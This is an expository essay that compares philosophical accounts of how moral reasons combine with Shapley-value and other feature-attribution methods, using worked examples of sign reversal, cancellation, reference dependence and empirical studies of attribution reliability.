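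Berker calls a rule quasi-additive if every reason makes a discernible difference to the total and always moves it towards that reason's own side. For smooth functions, his exact condition is that increasing any rᵢ never lowers the total. The right-making conception requires a quasi-additive rule, but most possible rules are not quasi-additive. Particularists believe that nobody can write the rule down, so Berker asks how they could know it is quasi-additive. An additive holist such as Tucker avoids this problem because additive rules are quasi-additive.

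The favouring conception defines a reason as something that counts in favour of an act, without mentioning rightness. Dancy defends this omission by pointing out that people sometimes go from a reason for jumping to jumping without first concluding that they ought to jump. Berker replies that people whose reasoning ends in an action must also combine their reasons somehow, so the same doubt arises about the rule for combining them.

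Berker compares the particularist's position to an altered version of Newton's physics. In the ordinary version, the Earth's pull on the Moon depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on the Moon is the sum of all the pulls on it. In the altered version, other bodies can cancel or reverse the Earth's pull, and no formula combines the pulls into a total. Knowing that the Earth pulls the Moon would not tell us how the Moon would move if the two were alone, how its motion would change if the Earth vanished, or which way the total force would tend. He thinks this would make the meaning of "pull" unclear, and that the particularist's use of "reason" is unclear in the same way.

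### Lechler's reply

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that particularists can speak of a reason in a particular case without knowing the whole rule, because they need only the part that applies there. Suppose that reasons add up in some contexts, that reasons against an act count double in others, and that there is no finite way to specify which contexts are which. Nobody could write down the complete rule, but a reason against the act would lower the total in either kind of context. Berker had anticipated rules of this kind and objected that even if each part treats reasons consistently, the whole rule may not. For example, a rule might add r₁ and r₂ but subtract a further 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10, so that strengthening the first reason for the act from 9 to 10 would lower the total by 499. Lechler accepts the example but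 says that only some combinations have this problem.

A harder problem is that Dancy himself denies that reasons are quasi-additive. He says that adding a second reason on the same side can weaken the overall case, and cites a joke about a restaurant whose food is terrible and whose portions are too small. Lechler finds the joke unconvincing as an example, since small portions are no drawback when the food is terrible, and offers a choice between two bars instead. Bar A has live music, which counts in its favour, but the musicians are bad, which counts against it. The people choosing then learn that the musicians play folk. They don't much like folk, so this also counts against bar A. But they mind bad playing less in folk music, so on balance the news makes them less reluctant to go.

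Lechler concludes that folk music makes a direct contribution against going and a larger indirect contribution in favour, by weakening another reason. Only the direct contribution has to match the side the reason is on, and here both are against going.

The reply works for a deliberator who can tell the two contributions apart, but it helps less for someone who sees only the totals. Suppose the bad playing counts 5 against going, folk music counts 1 against, and folk music also reduces the weight of the bad playing from 5 to 2. The total is −5 with the bad playing alone, −1 with folk music alone and −3 with both. In a model that returned these totals, folk music would have an effect of −1 by itself and +2 when added to the bad playing, which average to a Shapley value of +1/2. Folk music would get a positive score even though the people count it as a drawback throughout.

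Lechler also points out that Dancy and Berker describe weighing differently. Berker's combinatorial function takes in all the reasons at once, with their weights already settled. For Dancy, a person considers one fact at a time, revises the overall balance, and may revise the weights of earlier reasons too. Shapley's procedure also adds one item at a time, but it averages over every possible order, while a person deliberates in only one order. The news about folk music moves the people by +2 if they hear about the bad playing first, and by −1 if they hear about the folk music first.

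### Standalone and in-context effects

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes two measures of a feature's effect on a model, the standalone effect and the in-context effect, which resemble the isolation and removal conceptions. The standalone effect is the change in output when only this feature moves from its reference value to its actual value. The in-context effect is the change in output when the feature moves between the same two values while all the others are at their actual values. When the reference is a population, Oh calculates both effects against a sample of its members and averages the results. A feature is "reversed" if both averages are large enough to matter and have opposite signs.

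Researchers used both measures before Oh named them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies methods that explain a model by removing features, lists several that remove one feature from the complete set and one that adds a single feature to the empty set. Each measure puts all its weight on one context, while the Shapley value averages over many. With d features, the standalone and in-context effects each get a weight of 1/d in that average, so for two features the Shapley value is halfway between them. With ten features, each effect gets one tenth, and the other four fifths of the weight goes to contexts in which some of the other features have their actual values and the rest have reference values.

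Berker does not discuss models, and the comparison with his conceptions is only an analogy, but some of the philosophical difficulties also apply to models. Like the isolation test, the standalone effect leaves out the other facts of the case, so it is the same whenever the feature has the same value and cannot by itself show that context has reversed the feature. The in-context effect, like the removal test, varies with the rest of the case. But it also mixes a feature's own contribution with its influence on what other features contribute, which is what holists dislike about the removal test. This mixing is less of a problem for a model than for a theory of reasons, since someone who wants to know how the output depends on a feature can accept it.

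The analogy is weakest on isolation. Berker's test requires a situation in which nothing else is morally relevant. Measuring a standalone effect only sets the other features to their reference values, which may themselves be morally relevant.

### Pleasure that comes from another's pain

Suppose a model rates acts by the formula f = 2a − 3ab, where a is the agent's pleasure and b is the degree to which that pleasure comes from another's pain. Oh uses the same formula, with unnamed features, to test whether a method can recognise a reversal. Let both features range from 0 to 1, and let the reference be a population in which they are independent and evenly spread, so each averages 1/2. Since f = a(2 − 3b), more pleasure raises the rating if b is below 2/3 and lowers it if b is above 2/3.

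Consider an act with a = 0.9 and b = 0.75, which gives the agent intense pleasure, mostly from someone's pain. Because the features are independent, we can find the expected output for each set of features by putting the average of 0.5 in place of any feature that is absent:

| Features at their actual values | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 2(0.5) − 3(0.5)(0.5) | 0.25 |
| pleasure only | 2(0.9) − 3(0.9)(0.5) | 0.45 |
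| source only | 2(0.5) − 3(0.5)(0.75) | −0.125 |
| both | 2(0.9) − 3(0.9)(0.75) | −0.225 |

The standalone effect of pleasure is 0.45 − 0.25 = +0.2, and its in-context effect is −0.225 − (−0.125) = −0.1. The Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.05. For this act, raising a from 0.9 to 1 lowers the rating from −0.225 to −0.25, and lowering a to its average of 0.5 raises the rating to −0.125. But a reader would conclude from the positive Shapley value that the pleasure counted in favour of the act.

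The mismatch is not peculiar to these numbers. For any act, the three quantities are:

- standalone effect: 0.5 × (a − 0.5)
- in-context effect: (2 − 3b) × (a − 0.5)
- Shapley value: (1.25 − 1.5b) × (a − 0.5)

The in-context effect changes sign at b = 2/3, but the Shapley value does not change sign until b = 5/6. Between those two points they have opposite signs. For an act with a = 0.9, the values are:

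| b | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.35 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| 5/6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.2 | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

When b is above 5/6, the Shapley value has the right sign again, although it is much smaller than the in-context effect. Pleasure counts against the act in a third of the reference population, and in half of those cases pleasure's score has the wrong sign. For acts with less than average pleasure, the signs of the Shapley value and the in-context effect are both reversed, so the mismatch covers the same range of b.

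The delay arises because half of the Shapley value comes from a context in which b has its average value, 0.5. In this formula, that is the same as measuring the effect of pleasure midway between the actual b and the average. For the act with b = 0.75, the midpoint is 0.625, where pleasure still counts in favour. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if its baseline is the average act, because b rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.75 along the straight line from the baseline to this act, and so also averages 0.625.

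A reference that seems more natural makes the problem worse. Suppose the reference act has average pleasure, none of which comes from pain (a = 0.5 and b = 0). The Shapley value of pleasure is then (2 − 1.5b) × (a − 0.5). This is positive for any act with above-average pleasure, even when b is 1 and the pleasure is purely sadistic.

### Gender and department in an admissions formula

Opposite effects can also cancel out completely. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical algorithm that decides admissions from gender and department alone. It calculates g + d − 2gd and admits anyone whose result is above 0, where g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and each group divides equally between the departments, the reference output is 0. The standalone effect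 of gender is then g, and its in-context effect is g − 2gd. The Shapley value of gender is the average of the two, g(1 − d), which is 0 for every applicant to the department where d is 1. Likewise, the Shapley value of department is d(1 − g).

| Applicant | Output | Decision | Gender, standalone | Gender, in context | Gender, Shapley | Department, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman, d = 1 | 0 | reject | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
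| man, d = 1 | 2 | admit | −1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| woman, d = −1 | 2 | admit | +1 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| man, d = −1 | −4 | reject | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

In department d = 1, the algorithm admits every man and rejects every woman, so gender alone decides who gets in. Yet the Shapley value of gender is 0 for both sexes. The explanation attributes a man's admission entirely to his department, although that department rejects every woman. In department d = −1, where the algorithm admits every woman and rejects every man, gender gets +2 for women and −2 for men.

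An auditor who looked only at applicants to the first department could easily clear the algorithm. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) notes that a high Shapley value for a protected feature such as age or race may raise ethical or legal concerns. A score of zero would not raise those concerns. Combining the departments does not help if the auditor averages the signed scores. The score for gender then averages +1 for women and −1 for men, which suggests that the algorithm favours women. Women do have higher outputs on average, but the algorithm admits half of each sex.

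The exact zero also depends on which output the auditor explains. Suppose the auditor explains the decision itself, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The decision is an exclusive-or, because the algorithm admits an applicant if and only if g and d differ. Knowing either feature alone leaves the chance of admission at 1/2, so both standalone effects are 0. For a woman in the first department, the in-context effect of gender is −1/2, and gender and department each get a Shapley value of −1/4. Both features get +1/4 for every admitted applicant and −1/4 for every rejected applicant, so the auditor learns nothing from the scores beyond the decision. A year earlier, the same researchers had shown a more general form of this pattern in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). If a model multiplies independent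 features that each average zero, all the features get equal shares of the output, whatever their individual values.

Near-cancellation occurs in models trained on real data. *Shapley Residuals* describes a small decision tree trained to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.991, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The average predicted probability of occupation was 0.24. A light level of 320 raised this to 0.40 when the hour was unknown, but at ten o'clock the same light level lowered the probability from 0.25 to 0.01. These two effects, +0.16 and −0.24, average to −0.04, which is close to the score of zero given to a feature that the model ignores.

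### Wrong signs, cancellation and overgeneralising

The examples involve three different errors, and they do not all have the same remedy.

A score can have the wrong sign for the case it describes, as pleasure's score does when b is 0.75. This happens because the score averages the feature's effect in the actual context with its effects in hypothetical ones. An auditor can detect the error by calculating the in-context effect. This requires only one altered version of the case for each feature and each reference value, whereas an exact Shapley value may require every subset of the features.

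Cancellation to zero has the same source, but readers are less likely to notice it than the score of +0.05, which at least appears in the explanation as a claim they could check. Charts of Shapley values usually list features in descending order of absolute score, so a feature with a score near zero goes to the bottom and may be left out if the chart shows only the top few. An auditor can tell cancellation from real irrelevance by comparing the feature's standalone and in-context effects. Both are zero for a feature that the model ignores, but in the admissions example they are +1 and −1. With more than two features, large effects could also be hidden in other contexts, and *Shapley Residuals* proposes a measure of the dependence on context that a feature's score leaves out.

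The remaining error is to apply a correct sign from one case to others. When b is 0.9, pleasure has a score of −0.04 and an in-context effect of −0.28, and more pleasure would indeed lower the rating. But concluding that the model counts pleasure against acts in general would be wrong for two thirds of the reference population. Similarly, a score of +2 for gender is correct for a woman in department d = −1, but women in the other department are rejected because of their gender.

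Scoring a single case better can't prevent this error, because every number in the explanation may already be right. Kagan found the same mistake in arguments from paired cases. Avoiding it requires more cases, chosen to vary whatever might change the feature's polarity, which in these examples is the source of the pleasure and the department. An auditor who doesn't suspect that the department matters could examine a thousand applicants to one department without discovering the reversal.

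### Dividing credit and predicting changes

A defender of the Shapley value can accept all these figures and still deny that any score is mistaken. On this view, each score is a share of a total, not a prediction of what would happen if one feature changed. Sarpong and Commey draw the same distinction between distributing credit or blame for an output and measuring the effect of an intervention. They consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

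In the pleasure example, the total to divide is −0.475, which is the act's rating of −0.225 minus the average of 0.25. Pleasure alone accounts for +0.2 and its source alone for −0.375. The remaining −0.3 is an interaction, which arises because the pleasure is both greater than average and more dependent on pain. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each feature, which gives +0.05 for pleasure and −0.525 for its source.

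The in-context effects don't add up to this total because they assign the whole interaction to both features, giving −0.1 and −0.675, which sum to −0.775. The standalone effects assign it to neither and sum to −0.175. According to *Explaining by Removing*, both measures satisfy the symmetry, dummy and additivity properties, as the Shapley value does. Unlike them, the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency, which means its scores add up to the total. Whenever features interact, some scores that add up to the total must therefore differ from the in-context effects.

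Unequal splits of the interaction also add up. Someone who blames the cruelty for spoiling the pleasure might assign the whole −0.3 to the source, which gives scores of +0.2 for pleasure and −0.675 for its source. Someone who thinks the source only determines how the pleasure counts, much as Dancy's enablers and disablers do, would assign the −0.3 to pleasure, which gives −0.1 and −0.375. Both lists sum to −0.475, and each corresponds to one of the two orders that the Shapley value averages. The model's outputs give no basis for choosing between them. Whether pleasure gets a positive or a negative share depends on which feature one considers the reason and which the condition, a distinction the Shapley value leaves out by treating the two alike.

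The defence also explains some surprising signs that don't come from interaction. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the formula x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4, which takes 16 off the output. If x₂ is evenly spread from 2 to 5 in the population, the average deduction is 13, and x₂ gets a score of −3. If it is evenly spread from 2 to 8, the average deduction is 28, and the score is +12. Each score correctly compares this person's deduction with the average, but in both populations a small increase in x₂ would lower the output. Kumar and Venkatasubramanian's paper gives a one-feature example, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible output, 2, and the average output is 0, so x gets a score of +2 even though any increase in x would lower the output.

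So the defence correctly explains what the Shapley value measures, but it does less to justify how people use it. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used one to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. They also question whether the average is useful even to readers who understand it. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they care about some comparisons more than others, but a Shapley value averages over all the comparisons the method can construct.

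The two questions can produce different scores for the rejected woman in department d = 1. Her output and the average output are both 0, so there is no difference to divide between the features, and scores of zero are correct if the question is why her result differs from the average. She is more likely to ask why she was rejected when a man in the same department was admitted. An auditor can use the same method to answer that question by making the man the reference. His output is 2 and hers is 0. They are in the same department, so department gets a score of 0 and gender gets −2.

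This works because the two applicants differ in only one feature, so the Shapley value equals the in-context effect. If they differed in more, the in-context effect would again be only one term in the average, as Kumar and colleagues point out for references in general. Suppose the auditor compares the woman with a man whom the other department rejected. His output is −4. Changing his gender raises the output by 6 in his department and lowers it by 2 in hers. Gender therefore gets the average of the two effects, +2, even though the woman was rejected because of her gender.

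## How reliable the sign of an attribution is

The sign of a score can mislead even in a model with a single feature, as it did for f = 2 − (x − 1)². Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem arises for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the interventional form of SHAP meet both conditions.

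### Two models with the same score and opposite slopes

Suppose two models each have one feature, x, and the reference is x = 0. Model A's output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 1 per unit. Model B's output rises by 1 per unit until x reaches 2, then falls at the same rate. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at x = 3, so completeness requires that x get a score of +1 in each. But raising x from 3 to 3.5 raises model A's output to 1.5 and lowers model B's to 0.5. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether raising x further would raise or lower the output.

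Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of a score as someone conducting a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output behaves in one way when feature j stays within a distance δ of its actual value, for example that it rises with the feature. The alternative is that it behaves in another way, for example that it falls. A test h takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

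- Specificity is the lowest probability, among all models for which the null hypothesis is true, that the test accepts it.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, among all models for which the alternative is true, that the test rejects the null hypothesis.

A perfect test has 1 for both. A coin flip has 0.5 for both, and a test that always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem is that, for a rich enough class of models, every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

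specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing without looking at the model already achieves equality, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

The proof builds a pair like A and B for any two behaviours. Each model follows its assigned behaviour within a distance δ of the case and continues in a straight line beyond it, with a slope that can be chosen freely. Changing the slope changes the model's average output over the reference population but not its behaviour near the case. Completeness makes the score of a one-feature model equal to its output at the case minus that average, so a suitable slope can produce any score. Linearity extends the construction to models with more features. If the slopes are chosen to give both models a score of 0, the test returns the same number, h(0), for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(0) and its sensitivity at most h(0),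 which gives the inequality.

The construction needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and at least some of the reference population must lie farther than δ from it, because the compensating slope has to be placed beyond that distance. A single training example that far away is enough. Second, the class of models must contain every model that behaves in the chosen way near the case and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and anyone who knows the case and the reference can work out a linear model's slope from the score.

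The first assumption matters because many moral features are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues think their proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a model's output cannot rise and then fall across only two. If a two-valued feature does not interact with other features, its score always has the same sign as the difference its actual value makes. A wrong sign for "the crowd enjoys it" must therefore come from interaction, while a wrong sign for the amount of pleasure or an applicant's income can also come from how the output rises and falls as that feature alone changes.

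### How often the sign is wrong in a simple family

A test could fail to meet a guarantee that covers every model and still be right about nearly all the models anyone would train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, a family too simple for the theorem to apply. Here n is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and a comes from a standard normal distribution. They considered the case x = 1, where the average of xⁿ over the reference population, m, lies between 1/2 and 1.

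The slope at the case is na − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/n. The score is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m), and that threshold is greater than 2. If a falls between these thresholds, the score is negative even though raising x would raise the output. For example, x² − x with m = 0.75 has a score of −0.75 and a slope of +1. The gap between the thresholds always includes the range from 1/2 to 2, and a has a probability of about 0.29 of falling in that range. The gap never includes a negative a. The published lower and upper bounds on the chance of a wrong sign are therefore 0.25 and 0.5.

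The calculation also assumes that x averages zero in the reference population, a condition missing from the statement of the result. If x has a different average, the sign can be wrong less often. For example, it is wrong about 18% of the time when n is 2, x averages 0.5 and x² averages 0.55.

These models have one feature each, so none of their errors come from one feature reversing another. The same errors can occur in any model without interactions, and they add to the ones that interactions cause. The in-context effect, which gave the right sign in the pleasure example, does not catch them either. With only one feature it is identical to the Shapley value, because both compare the model's output at the reference value with its output at the actual value. To catch these errors, an auditor has to move the feature only a short way from its actual value and run the model again.

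### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might behave better than the worst cases in a proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments in 2022 on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in E. coli and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starts, drew 20 test examples, and scored the features by several methods. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels.

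The true answers came from 20 copies of each example, with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The recourse task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output, and the test predicted "raising" if the feature's attribution score exceeded a threshold. The spurious-feature task was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and the test used the absolute value of the score. Repeating each test at 40 thresholds produced a curve of true against false positives.

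For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, almost all the curves lay close to the diagonal that represents guessing. Three methods that are more local did much better on some of the tables: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the case) and LIME. On other tasks these three were also no better than guessing, and on the images every method was close to guessing. The results appear only as curves, without a summary figure for accuracy, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

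Part of that advantage may come from the recourse test itself. In a linear model with a positive coefficient, a feature that is below average gets a negative SHAP score, although raising it would raise the output. A test that uses only the score will get this case wrong, but someone who also knows that the feature is below average can correct for it. Gradients and LIME coefficients need no such correction. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. The method generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below, than when it was the average. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the test because published work uses scores in this way, so their result is a fair warning about that practice. This objection does not apply to the theorem, because its tests may take the case and the reference into account.

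They recommend deciding on a specific question and then querying the model to answer it. For the spurious-feature task, they consider whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, assuming the output can change no faster than the feature. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of 92% and never report one that isn't there. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten pixels they estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Checking one consideration in one case takes far fewer runs.

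### Replies to the theorem

Later researchers have mostly accepted the theorem but disagreed about its importance. *VARSHAP* (2025) takes it as a reason to replace SHAP with a more local method. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that the negative results concern a score at a single point. They argue that all the questions in the theorem become easy to answer if we also calculate the scores at neighbouring values of the feature.

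For models A and B, comparing scores at neighbouring values reveals the direction, since both scores are 1 at x = 3 and become 1.5 and 0.5 at x = 3.5. But those scores are just the outputs minus a constant, so the reader could have run the model at 3.5 and skipped the attribution. With several features, the complete list of scores at each neighbouring value also reveals the direction, because the scores sum to the output minus the reference output. The feature's own score is not enough. In the pleasure example, raising the pleasure of the mostly sadistic act from 0.9 to 1 raises pleasure's score slightly while the rating falls.

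Enouen and Liu think the real weakness of SHAP is its handling of interactions, not the weakness the theorem draws attention to. The theorem's tests vary one feature at a time, so they cannot expose problems with interactions. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models only if the models in that class contain no interactions. They therefore propose a practical check: train a generalised additive model, a sum of one-feature curves, on the same data. If it matches the original model, SHAP scores are generally safe to use.

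On their own data, the additive model is often less accurate than a model that can combine features. In predicting hourly demand for shared bicycles, the additive model had an error of 17.4%, compared with 6.59% for a neural network. Adding 20 interactions of two or three features to the additive model cut its error to 6.23%. The hour of day affects demand differently on working days and at weekends, and a sum of separate curves cannot represent that. In naming bird species from photographs, the additive model was right 33.2% of the time and the full network 65.0%.

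Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. At least one of the three highest-scoring features differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and in 87.6% when one model was tree-based and the other linear. An additive model may therefore be accurate even if the original model is not additive.

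A check on the original model avoids this difficulty. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if each feature's SHAP value barely changes with the other features throughout some region, the model is nearly additive there. With d features and a variation of at most ε, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound is loose when there are many features, but it applies to the model under audit and can be limited to the cases of interest. The check rules out reversals caused by other features, but it doesn't address the problem of a curved feature, since models A and B are both perfectly additive. Addressing that problem requires plotting the scores across the feature's values.

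### How often explanations leave out an interaction

If interactions were rare in practice, additive scores would seldom mislead in the ways that matter most for contested reasons. To count interactions, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, fitted four models to each of 28 datasets with binary outcomes. One was a random forest, and the other three were boosted ensembles whose trees could combine at most one, two and three features respectively. The researchers explained 50 cases per model, for 5,600 explanations in total. Their method, iBreakDown, compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects. It reports the pair as an interaction if the difference is large enough to rank ahead of the features' separate contributions.

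According to their text, about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. Their tables do not support that figure. The counts in them add up to 2,036 explanations, or 36%:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, up to three features | 650 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, up to two features | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, one feature | 205 | 15% |

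The last row measures false alarms, because an ensemble of one-feature trees is additive by design, so any interaction detected there is false. Gosiewska and Biecek explain these detections by correlations in the data. Even allowing for false alarms, interactions were common in the models that could represent them. The benchmark doesn't show how many signs were wrong. An interaction may strengthen or weaken a feature's effect without reversing it, and the pleasure example was misleading for only part of its range.

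### Disagreement between methods about the sign

Gosiewska and Biecek also give one case in which the sign depends on the method. They trained a random forest on data about Titanic passengers and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival. Break Down, which Staniak and Biecek introduced in 2018, adds the features in a single order.

| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Break Down: sex, class, age | Break Down: sex, age, class |
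|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.09 | +0.41 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | +0.24 | −0.03 | −0.07 | +0.48 |
| Age | +0.41 | −0.16 | +0.81 | +0.27 |

LIME and SHAP disagree about the sign of every feature. The two Break Down lists show why the sign for class is unreliable. Travelling in second class lowered the predicted chance of survival by 7 percentage points for a male passenger of unknown age, but raised it by 48 points for a small boy, because the forest gave children in third class much worse odds. The SHAP score of +0.24 for class is an average that includes both numbers.

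*XALIGN* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement when it compared LIME with two ways of computing Shapley values, one that uses the structure of decision trees and one that relies on sampling, on a weather problem and on German credit data. The three methods did not always give the same direction to the same range of a feature's values. The possible causes it lists include interactions, sparse data and unstable behaviour near the case. It also notes that when a model chooses among three classes, each feature has a separate sign for each class, so the reader needs to know which class an explanation is about to interpret a positive sign.

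One case and a few case studies are not enough to estimate how often attributions disagree in sign. Larger comparisons tend to count changes in the ranking of features rather than in their signs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns strongly correlated features, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. If someone retrains the same type of model 20 times from different random starts, SHAP may rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. The ranking can change while every sign stays the same, so these figures do not measure how often signs disagree.

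Disagreement between methods is also ambiguous evidence of error. Two correct calculations can use different value functions, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the conditions behind the Shapley value do not determine which one to use. LIME measures something different again. If two methods share a value function and a reference and still disagree, at least one result contains a numerical error. Otherwise the disagreement may only show that the feature's effect varies with the comparison, as one would expect of a reason that changes sides.

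Numerical error is not negligible. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the popular SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The software ranked the features correctly in only 3.5% of cases.

### Features that could not have mattered

The same paper makes a different criticism, based on a logical definition of relevance, that would apply even to exact scores. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

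Huang and Marques-Silva use a model with three yes/no features that returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. This could describe a letting agent who judges students by their guarantor and everyone else by their own income. Suppose a student has a poor guarantor and a good income. The agent refuses, and would do so whatever the student's income, so income is irrelevant. In Dancy's terms, being a student disables income as a reason to accept. Income still gets a positive Shapley value, +1/8, if all combinations are equally likely in the reference population.

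A relevant feature can also score zero. If the student's guarantor is good as well, the agent accepts. A good guarantor is sufficient together with either a good income or being a student, so all three features are relevant. Yet being a student scores 0. Learning that the applicant is a student raises the expected output by 1/4 when only the guarantor is known, and lowers it by 1/4 when only the income is known. The standalone and in-context effects are also zero, so comparing them would not reveal this cancellation, although it did reveal the one in the admissions example.

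To see how common such mismatches are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, in all 16 cases each:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one such case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% |

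These percentages overstate how often a single explanation has the problem, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Relevant features received a score of zero 43,008 times in more than a million cases. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the two researchers prove that the mismatches also occur in larger functions by constructing examples with arbitrarily many features. In some of these, an irrelevant feature has the largest score. Their *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines two decision trees from earlier publications. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases for a tree for diagnosing a disease, and in 82 of 486 for a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe.

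One objection is that Shapley values are not meant to measure relevance. Relevance concerns what the actual feature values guarantee, whereas a Shapley value averages over situations in which some of those values are unknown. Someone who does not yet know that the applicant is a student should expect a good income to help, and the score of +1/8 correctly reflects that expectation. The score is also consistent with the dummy property, because income makes a difference to some sets of features.

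Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection. They answer that earlier advocates of Shapley values promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction, so people will take a nonzero score as a sign of influence. They also prove that an irrelevant feature never belongs to a minimal set of changes that would alter the output. The refused student could look for a better guarantor, but improving an already good income would not change the decision. Their argument is strong against using the scores as advice but weak against using them to divide up a total.

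Relevance would be a poor replacement for the signed score. It treats every combination of values as possible, including those that never occur, and finding all the minimal sufficient sets can take exponential time. It also has no sign, so the accepted student learns that being a student is relevant, but not whether it helped.

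## Apparent reversals that come from the reference point or from correlated data

The sign of a Shapley value can change while the model and the case stay the same. The mostly sadistic act in the pleasure example (f = 2a − 3ab, with a = 0.9 for pleasure and b = 0.75 for its source in pain) has a rating of −0.225, and its pleasure scored +0.05 against a whole population of acts. With a single act as the reference, the scores are:

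| Reference act | Its rating | Difference to explain | Score for pleasure | Score for source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average pleasure, none from pain (0.5, 0) | 1 | −1.225 | +0.35 | −1.575 |
| average pleasure, all from pain (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.275 | −0.25 | +0.525 |

Each score for pleasure is the average of two effects of raising a from 0.5 to 0.9. With the source at its actual value of 0.75, the increase lowers the rating by 0.1 whichever reference we use. With the source at its reference value, the increase raises the rating by 0.8 if the reference pleasure is innocent and lowers it by 0.4 if it is purely sadistic.

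*The Explanation Game* (2019) treats a score against a population as the average of many single-reference scores. The average can hide a lot of disagreement among those scores. In the population that gave pleasure a score of +0.05, 43% of the acts would give it a negative score if used as the only reference.

### Each reference asks a different question

Compared with the innocent reference, this act rates far lower because of the source of its pleasure, although the extra pleasure makes up some of the difference. The act rates higher than the sadistic reference, a pleasure taken entirely in pain, because less of its pleasure comes from pain, although there is more pleasure overall.

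Sarpong and Commey make the same point with their product example, f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Each feature scored 1/2 against (0, 0), but against (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs between the case and the reference. They consider dependence on the reference a fault only if researchers don't say which reference they used, or present their attribution as the only correct one. They also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the same network with two baselines and concludes that neither result is wrong. It warns that a variable may seem important only because its value is far from the baseline.

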